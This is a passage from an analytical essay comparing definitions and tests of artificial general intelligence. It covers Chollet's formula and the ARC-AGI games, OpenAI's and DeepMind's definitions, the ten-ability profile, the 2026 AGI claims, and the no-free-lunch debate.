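*P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's starting state already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so storing a poetry anthology in a chess program's memory doesn't give it more priors about chess.

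*E* is experience, the relevant information that the system receives during training and has not yet absorbed. Noise and material the system has already mastered don't count. If a fast learner absorbs everything in 10 steps and a slow one needs 100, all 100 count as experience for the slow learner, but only the first 10 count for the fast one, even if its training continues.

*GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution left unexplained by the system's starting state together with the shortest program that handled the training situations perfectly. (Chollet describes it as the share they do explain, but his equation gives the remainder.) If what worked in training also works in the test, *GD* is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

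Suppose the shortest good solution to some task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners start with 100 bits of it. The fast one reaches the threshold after 300 bits of relevant new information. The slow one needs to see much of the same information several times, and each repetition counts until the learner has absorbed it, so its total is 1,100 bits. A third system starts with the whole solution built in.

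| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Built-in expert | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three end up able to do the task. The fast learner scores three times as high as the slow one, and the built-in expert scores zero because it had nothing to learn.

One can count a language model's training as experience, or take the finished model as the starting point and count what it learned as priors. Either way, what it already knows about the task goes in the denominator. Solving a Python exercise is therefore better evidence of intelligence in the pre-1931 model than in a model that had read much of the world's code.

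The formula has some of the same weaknesses as Legg and Hutter's. Nobody can compute it exactly, and its result depends on choices of scope and value that can't be derived mathematically. Chollet accepts the second point. He thinks a measure of intelligence has to be relative to some scope, and he proposes the tasks that matter to humans. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *GD*, *P* and *E* also leave out computing time and energy, though he suggests that one could add them.

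In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in the form of a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. The telephone call to Lee Sedol illustrates the problem. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system returns to its starting state before each new task, so it loses what it learned about sleep before it plays Go. A system could therefore score very well on his formula without ever forming a plan that combines two domains. Chollet says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning, which would presumably fix this, but as it stands it measures only the first half of what Yudkowsky describes.

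### The ARC-AGI tests

Because the formula is uncomputable, Chollet also designed a test based on the same idea. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To keep priors roughly equal, the puzzles assume only a basic grasp of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Humans probably have this grasp from birth, and some developmental psychologists call it core knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

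Machines have since caught up with both, partly by means that Chollet had hoped to exclude. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them, until few new puzzles differ much from those in its training data. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that this happened, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the test's number codes into colours while solving one puzzle, although its instructions neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC.

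ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then win a series of levels that build on one another. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different, the designers looked at whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

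On each level, the scorer divides a human baseline by the AI's number of moves and squares the result, so an AI that needs 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game of five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves in the game count. The number of moves therefore stands in for *E*, the amount of experience the player needed.

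At launch, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, and scores have risen very quickly since. In the table, a harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model can keep from one move to the next.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
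| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays it in about as few moves as a person does. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines even when machines could finish the games.

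The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of ten people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

### One model, two scores

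The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes mostly from memory. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps its private reasoning from move to move and condenses the history when it grows too long. The 99.9 per cent came from a lower reasoning setting than the 62.7, but at the maximum setting the second harness still reached 98.6 per cent. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result under the standard harness, so keeping its earlier reasoning helped far more than reasoning longer about each move.

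OpenAI had found the same pattern in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. In long games, the oldest moves were also dropped from the list. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, which suggests that the lower score understated its ability to learn.

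The model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement was in the learning of the whole system, including its memory. That fits the definition, which covers what a system can learn to do, wherever it stores what it learns. But it raises the worry that a harness could supply the intelligence itself, which the foundation had already seen happen. A harness that researchers had built with knowledge of three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a further one. Chollet's answer, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was to forbid harnesses built for the test but allow general-purpose settings that any customer can use. The harness that preserves reasoning meets that rule, and its high score is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can learn than the lower one. The lower score is still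 useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

Even so, ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, follow fixed rules, and have a definite way to win, unlike learning a trade or running a laboratory. A high score shows efficient learning within one format, but the definition covers everything humans can learn.

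Another reason for caution follows from Chollet's formula. Counting moves measures the experience a model needs during a game, but not how much it practised on similar games beforehand. The foundation tries to limit such practice by withholding most of its games and making them unlike the public ones, but it can't control what companies train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did very well where the mechanics were common, but worse than its predecessor where a game combined rules in a less familiar way. That pattern would fit training on games of the same type, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether any took place.

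In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither gave a definition or a test. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### A fast learner that knows nothing, and a slow one that knows a great deal

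Suppose one machine knows no field but can master any field in 10 lessons, while another already knows 90 fields but needs 100 lessons for each new one. The first machine ranks far higher under Chollet's definition and also higher under Voss's, though an employer would hire the second.

After *L* lessons, the fast learner knows *L*/10 fields and the slow one knows 90 + *L*/100. After 1,000 lessons, both know 100 fields. If the world contains only 100 fields, the fast learner never gets ahead. If it contains 200, the fast learner knows all of them after 2,000 lessons, when the slow one knows 110. The practical value of learning quickly therefore depends on how much there is still to learn and how long one is willing to wait.

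The two machines are closer in generality on Yudkowsky's account than on Chollet's. Both can learn new domains, so both are general to some degree, and for now the slow one has far more knowledge for building plans that cross domains. A third machine that knew the same 90 fields but couldn't learn at all would be a bundle of 90 narrow systems by any of these definitions, however useful it was. Nobody would notice what it lacked until somebody needed a 91st field, where it would be helpless.

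In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to combine great knowledge with slow learning. It had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but scored only 7.8 per cent on games that members of the public could finish without instructions. The harness partly explained the low score, but even with its reasoning preserved, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, below the estimated human average. Skill at the hardest problems in a well-studied field therefore does not guarantee quick learning in an unfamiliar one, at least in a machine.

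The hard case is also a little artificial, because what a learner already knows affects how fast it learns. Someone who knows physics will learn engineering faster, and Chollet admits that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is partly a matter of choice. The slow machine might need only 50 lessons for its ninety-first field because that field resembles several of the others. The fast machine can be ignorant of every field, but it must start with assumptions that suit the world it will learn about. Any set of examples, like the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, fits many rules, so a learner needs some assumptions about which rules are more likely. Humans start with assumptions about objects, space and other agents, and Chollet regards these as the source of their ability to learn so much from so little.

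## Definitions that compare a system with humans

Several well-known definitions of AGI compare a system with humans. They differ in which people they compare it with and in how much it can lack and still count as AGI.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements. The system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every action.

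The definition requires a system to "outperform" humans, so a machine exactly as good as a human worker at every job would not be AGI. But it only has to do so at "most" valuable work, so a system could be useless at nearly half of that work and still qualify. Work that nobody pays for doesn't count, so a system could also qualify without being able to comfort a friend.

How much a gap matters depends on how one measures "most", which the Charter doesn't specify. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $120,000 each. A system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the engineers is AGI if one counts workers, since clerks are 60 per cent of them, but not if one counts wages, since clerks earn only a third of the total. The share measured by wages can also change. If the system takes over the clerks' work for $100,000 a year in total, clerical work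 falls to about 2 per cent of what employers spend, and the system is further from "most" even though its abilities haven't changed.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected more broadly in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She saw no reason why economic value should define the threshold for general intelligence.

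In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raised two further problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. A system also seems to need customers before it can show its economic value, but law or custom might keep a capable machine out of hospitals and courts. They would judge a system by what it could do if people let it. They also inferred that "work" probably doesn't include physical work such as plumbing, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. If "work" does include it, a system without a body has a very large gap in its abilities.

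OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work and is even harder to test.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, wanted to replace a single threshold with a scale. They grade systems separately on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Performance has five levels above "No AI". The table gives their examples from 2023.

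| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
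| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 per cent of the people in the comparison. From level 2 upwards, those people are adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "General" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

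A general system is rated at the highest level whose standard it meets on most tasks. In September 2023, the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated these models Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, while OpenAI's definition came closer to level 4.

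A system's level then depends on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and at the 60th on another 25, and fails the other five completely. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 90 tasks, the system is only Competent, and if it means all 100, the system doesn't reach even the lowest level.

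Morris and colleagues declined to choose a percentage. They expected it to be very high but below 100, because individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent. This allows for some gaps, so the system in the example would probably be Competent. But they also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not AGI at some level. Taken literally, this means a few failures would disqualify a system that passed almost everything. The two statements are consistent only if "tasks" in the second means many tasks.

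They also left open whether a system must be able to do certain tasks to count as general. The best candidate for a required task is learning new skills, which they call essential to generality because designers can't prepare a system for every possible use. If learning is required, a system that can't learn doesn't count as general, however well it does on other tasks, whereas a system that knows no chemistry fails only a few of the many tasks.

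According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. They proposed five grades instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. These grades would help classify a system that could handle law, medicine and accounting but nothing else, since it is broader than Deep Blue but narrower than a person.

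### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper has more than thirty authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They base their measure of versatility on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory places Spearman's general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines and gave each 10 points out of 100.

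| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
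| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. It also scored zero on parts of other areas, with 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) and zero for both visual reasoning and the card-sorting task.

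A gap in knowledge lowers the score very little on this scale. All of science counts for 2 points, so a system that knew plenty of physics and biology but no chemistry would lose less than 2. Programming isn't on the list, so the well-read lawyer of 1930 loses nothing directly for being unable to program, though he does lose points in history because one sample question is about the end of the Cold War. A system that can't store anything new loses 10 points, more than it would lose for total ignorance of science, social science, history and culture combined.

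However, only a score of 100 signifies AGI, so on a strict reading the missing chemistry disqualifies a system. Hendrycks and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they admit that their knowledge questions are only a selection and that their equal weights are one reasonable choice among many. Few well-educated adults would score 100 either. According to the paper, that score represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, including musical judgement.

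The theory rests on factor analysis, so, like Spearman's table, it can't reveal an ability that all the test-takers have equally. A machine could lack an ability that every human has and that there has never been a reason to include in human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues added some tasks with machines in mind, such as holding a spoken conversation without long delays, but there is no guarantee that these cover all such abilities.

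The scores are now old. On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used figures from their 2025 table. Newer models would probably score above zero on at least one task where GPT-5 scored zero, the card-sorting task. It requires a player to infer a hidden rule from feedback, and newer models do something similar, and harder, in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

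### A system that forgets everything overnight

Suppose a system does everything superbly but retains nothing it learns from one day to the next. It can learn a card game on Monday and play it well by evening, but by Tuesday morning it has forgotten the game.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a system that gets full marks on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. It scores 90, so it isn't AGI, but the total makes it look very close. They warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit such a system, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, the lowest score, which is 0 here, would summarize the system better than the total does.

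Under the Levels, the answer is less stable because it depends on how many tasks a system must pass. Suppose that 12 of the 100 tasks in the benchmark require remembering something overnight, and that the system is at the 95th percentile on the other 88. It is an Expert AGI if a majority of tasks is enough, but if 90 are required, it isn't a general AI of any level, because it fails the same 12 tasks even at the lowest standard. Requiring the system to learn new skills doesn't settle the matter, since someone would then have to decide whether a skill it forgets overnight counts as learned.

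Under OpenAI's definition, whether a system counts as AGI depends on how employers organise their work. Suppose 40 per cent of the economy's wages pay for work that a person can finish in a day, such as translating a letter. The rest pays for work that builds on earlier weeks, such as teaching a class. A system that outperforms people only at the first kind of work does not qualify. If employers then start giving it a file of notes each morning, and this lets it take on a third of the longer work as well, it reaches 60 per cent and counts as AGI, although nobody has changed the model.

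Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept that the notes fix the memory problem. They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up a weakness, and their main example is a model that can't remember what it has read and so rereads a huge amount of text every session. They think this is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They may be right about the cost, but an employer has no reason to care how the system remembers as long as the class gets taught. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the comparison. The notes should count if we want to know whether a machine will replace teachers, but not if we want to know what the model still lacks.

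### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business website, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for the company's mission.

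He could have used an existing definition. Years earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had defined AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* in almost the same words as the Charter.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but by a much easier standard, an AI that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* noted that he had called the term AGI effectively meaningless not long before the September post. Fortune (2026) quoted Marcus asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. Huang clearly did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't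 show that the claim is false.

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed. Its list begins with Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and includes tests of employment, university study and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, as well as the Levels of AGI. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities in the list. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

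OpenAI's results for Astra are the most directly relevant to its own definition. The model scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. But the definition requires a system to outperform humans, and these scores only measure how much of each test Astra passed. A score of 41.4 per cent would be impressive if office workers scored 30 per cent on the same tasks, but not if they scored 90. For speed, Business Standard reported a comparison with Astra's predecessor, which took 75 minutes per task in a test of operating a computer, against about 40 for Astra.

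AI looks less capable when reliability is taken into account. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80 per cent. Few employers would accept a 50 per cent success rate from an accountant. The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in four months, in part because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave too readily.

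The AGI Society also pointed out that it matters which system did what. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. A company can have one model that excels at mathematics and another that excels at office work without having a single system that excels at both.

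### Ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang with his own list, which comes from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, describes the bet. Brundage expects fast progress, and he wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He is staking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. They agreed in December 2024 that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved.

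In the authors' view, four of the tasks need only the abilities of an ordinary adult: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description in ordinary language. The other four, which are at the limit of what the best people can do, are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Using ten completely separate systems is not allowed, but each task can involve some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's labour.

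Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus said Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria and fell short of AGI by conventional definitions. Meeting so few criteria doesn't establish that Astra falls short by those definitions. A system that managed all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, so it would need at least two of the four hardest to reach eight. Most adults would score about four, and almost nobody in history could have reached eight, yet people are the standard example of general intelligence. Success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, as the two men agreed, but failure is weak evidence against it unless one looks at which tasks the system failed. If Astra can't reliably follow the plot of a film, that counts against it much more than its lack of a Nobel Prize.

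*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, made a similar complaint, that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Forrester concluded that AGI was here under a definition it had published in August 2025. But the lowest stage in its scheme, which it said Astra had reached, requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most researchers would call that narrow AI. Forrester also noted that Astra lost what it learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games at the end of each run, the same weakness that gave GPT-5 its zero.

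Other sceptics doubted that any test could settle the matter. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He suspected that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test. Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI, arguing that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But that is a reason to withhold judgement either way. Huxiu argued that the disagreement itself proves that AGI hasn't arrived, since a real AGI would end the argument. This seems wrong, because people who disagree about what counts as AGI can keep arguing however capable the machine becomes.

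### Which humans?

Johnson's main objection applies to every definition of this kind. When someone says that a system is smarter than humans, she asks which humans, at what, under which conditions, and with what tools and memory. The definitions use different comparison groups. OpenAI compares a system with "humans", Morris and colleagues with adults who have the relevant skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult.

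The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose one adult in 1,000 can read Latin, and a machine translates it better than 30 per cent of those who can. Compared with all adults, the machine is above the 99.9th percentile, which would be Exceptional, because it beats everyone who can't read Latin. Compared only with people who read Latin, it is at the 30th percentile, which is below Competent.

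Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which avoids rating a poor translator as Exceptional. But a Competent AGI then has to match the median Latinist at Latin, the median tax lawyer at tax law, the median programmer at programming, and so on through most cognitive tasks, which no human comes close to doing. So a machine can be at human level on each task and far beyond any single human overall. This is one reason why people who agree about a machine's test results can disagree about whether it is human-level. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to describe one educated person rather than a "superhuman aggregate", but only an unusually accomplished person could get their perfect score.

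Differences in schooling also complicate the comparison. A well-educated adult of 1930 knew nothing of the Cold War, and one in Beijing today might do badly on tests that assume native English, a bias that Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Access to tools matters too. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which may be most usefully compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver. If testers let people use AI, the human standard will rise as AI improves and people come to rely on it at work.

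The conditions of the test can matter just as much. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) discusses a DeepMind program that researchers had said played the video game Breakout at human level. A change as small as adjusting the screen's brightness badly damaged its play, though people hardly notice such a change. The paper calls "human-level performance" meaningless as a measure of progress towards AGI, and proposes reserving the phrase for tests in which a system must learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar conditions and tasks.

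A definition that compares a system with humans can be vague and still have meaning. A person can be tall even though nobody has fixed the height at which tallness begins, and Deep Blue falls short of human breadth whichever adult it is compared with. The vagueness causes problems near the boundary, where Astra seems to be. Researchers can reduce it by saying exactly which people they tested, with which tools and for how long, but few have done so. A percentile means little unless people have been tested, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the Levels, says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

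The best argument for defining general intelligence by comparison with humans is that nobody has a better standard. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, which is the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for starting from human psychology. The alternatives require choices that are at least as arbitrary. Legg and Hutter's score leaves humans out, but its results depend on the choice of a reference machine. Chollet needed a set of tasks to average over, and he chose tasks that matter to humans.

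But the example of humans shows only that the full set of human abilities is enough for general intelligence, not which of them are necessary. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a blind mathematician would lose all 10 points for vision and another 4 for visual working memory, so she could score at most 86. Nobody doubts that she is generally intelligent, yet she would score lower than the machine that forgets everything overnight.

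## Whether any mind is general, and how generality comes in degrees

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, disputes that humans have general intelligence, though they are usually taken as the one example of it. At a summit in India in February 2026, he called humans "extremely specialised", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He said people think they are general only because they can't imagine problems they couldn't understand. If he is right, a machine could match people at everything and still lack general intelligence.

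### The no-free-lunch theorem

Part of the case against generality comes from mathematics. The best-known no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that every method has the same average success over all possible problems.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of two points, A and B. There are four such functions. A learner sees the value at A and has to predict the value at B, and it could follow any of four rules.

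| Value at A | Value at B | Predict the same | Predict the opposite | Always predict 0 | Always predict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule is right for two of the four functions, which is no better than tossing a coin. Whatever the learner sees at A, two functions fit it, and they disagree about B. More data doesn't help, because a learner who has seen the values at 19 of 20 points is still left with two functions that fit all 19 and disagree about the last.

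*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) suggested that the theorem would not apply to an AI that could choose among many algorithms. It would still apply, because a method for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. For example, a learner might use the rule "repeat the last value" after a 0 and the rule "predict the opposite of the last value" after a 1. Together, these rules amount to always predicting 0.

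The theorem depends on giving all the functions equal weight. If the first and last functions in the table each had a probability of 0.4, and the middle two had 0.1 each, "predict the same" would be right 80 per cent of the time and "predict the opposite" only 20 per cent. The actual world is more like this, since tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's. Chollet similarly argues, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks.

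Equal weighting also fills the average with problems that contain nothing to learn. With 20 points there are 1,048,576 functions, but only 1,023 programs are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 can have a description that short. The great majority look like a record of coin tosses, and failing to predict them is hardly a defect in a mind. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and with that weighting some methods do far better than others.

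The theorem is therefore a poor argument that humans are specialised. On the uniform average, a person does no better than chance at any kind of prediction, so if the result proved that people lack generality, it would also prove that they are no good at anything. A specialist also has no advantage unless the problems it will meet are more probable than the rest, and anyone who assumes that some problems are more probable can also allow for a learner whose assumptions suit many domains.

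### The case that humans are specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague argue that human intelligence is specialised and that AGI is the wrong goal for AI research. In their view, evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world. That would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that people find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with a good chess program, which isn't particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

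But the dispute is about how many different things people can learn, and this evidence is only about how well they play chess. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet millions of people have learned it, along with algebra and typing.

Tasks that people can't learn at all would be better evidence. Yampolskiy quotes a 2019 example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random order. Every signal would still arrive, but LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because connections in the visual part of the brain are mostly local. He is probably right. But a programmer with a computer could probably undo the scrambling by finding which fibres are often active together, since neighbouring points in a scene tend to be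 equally bright. So even if the child's visual system couldn't learn the task, people could find another way to do it.

Yampolskiy agrees with LeCun that humans are not general, but he sets a very high standard. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so one counterexample is enough to rule humans out. His examples include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling whether someone smokes from a photograph of the back of their eye, which machines can do but people without computers can't. He accepts that this definition makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing. His definition is closer to universality, or success in every possible environment, which few people mean when they call humans general.

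Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each, so a specialist will beat it. They therefore think one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. This would follow if tasks had nothing in common. But tasks can share skills. Suppose 50 office jobs all require the same 500 hours of training in reading, writing and arithmetic, and each needs another 10 hours of its own. A specialist needs 510 hours to learn one job, and a generalist needs 1,000 hours to learn all 50. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but point out that tasks can also compete for a system's capacity, so that training on one makes it worse at another. Which effect is larger surely varies from case to case.

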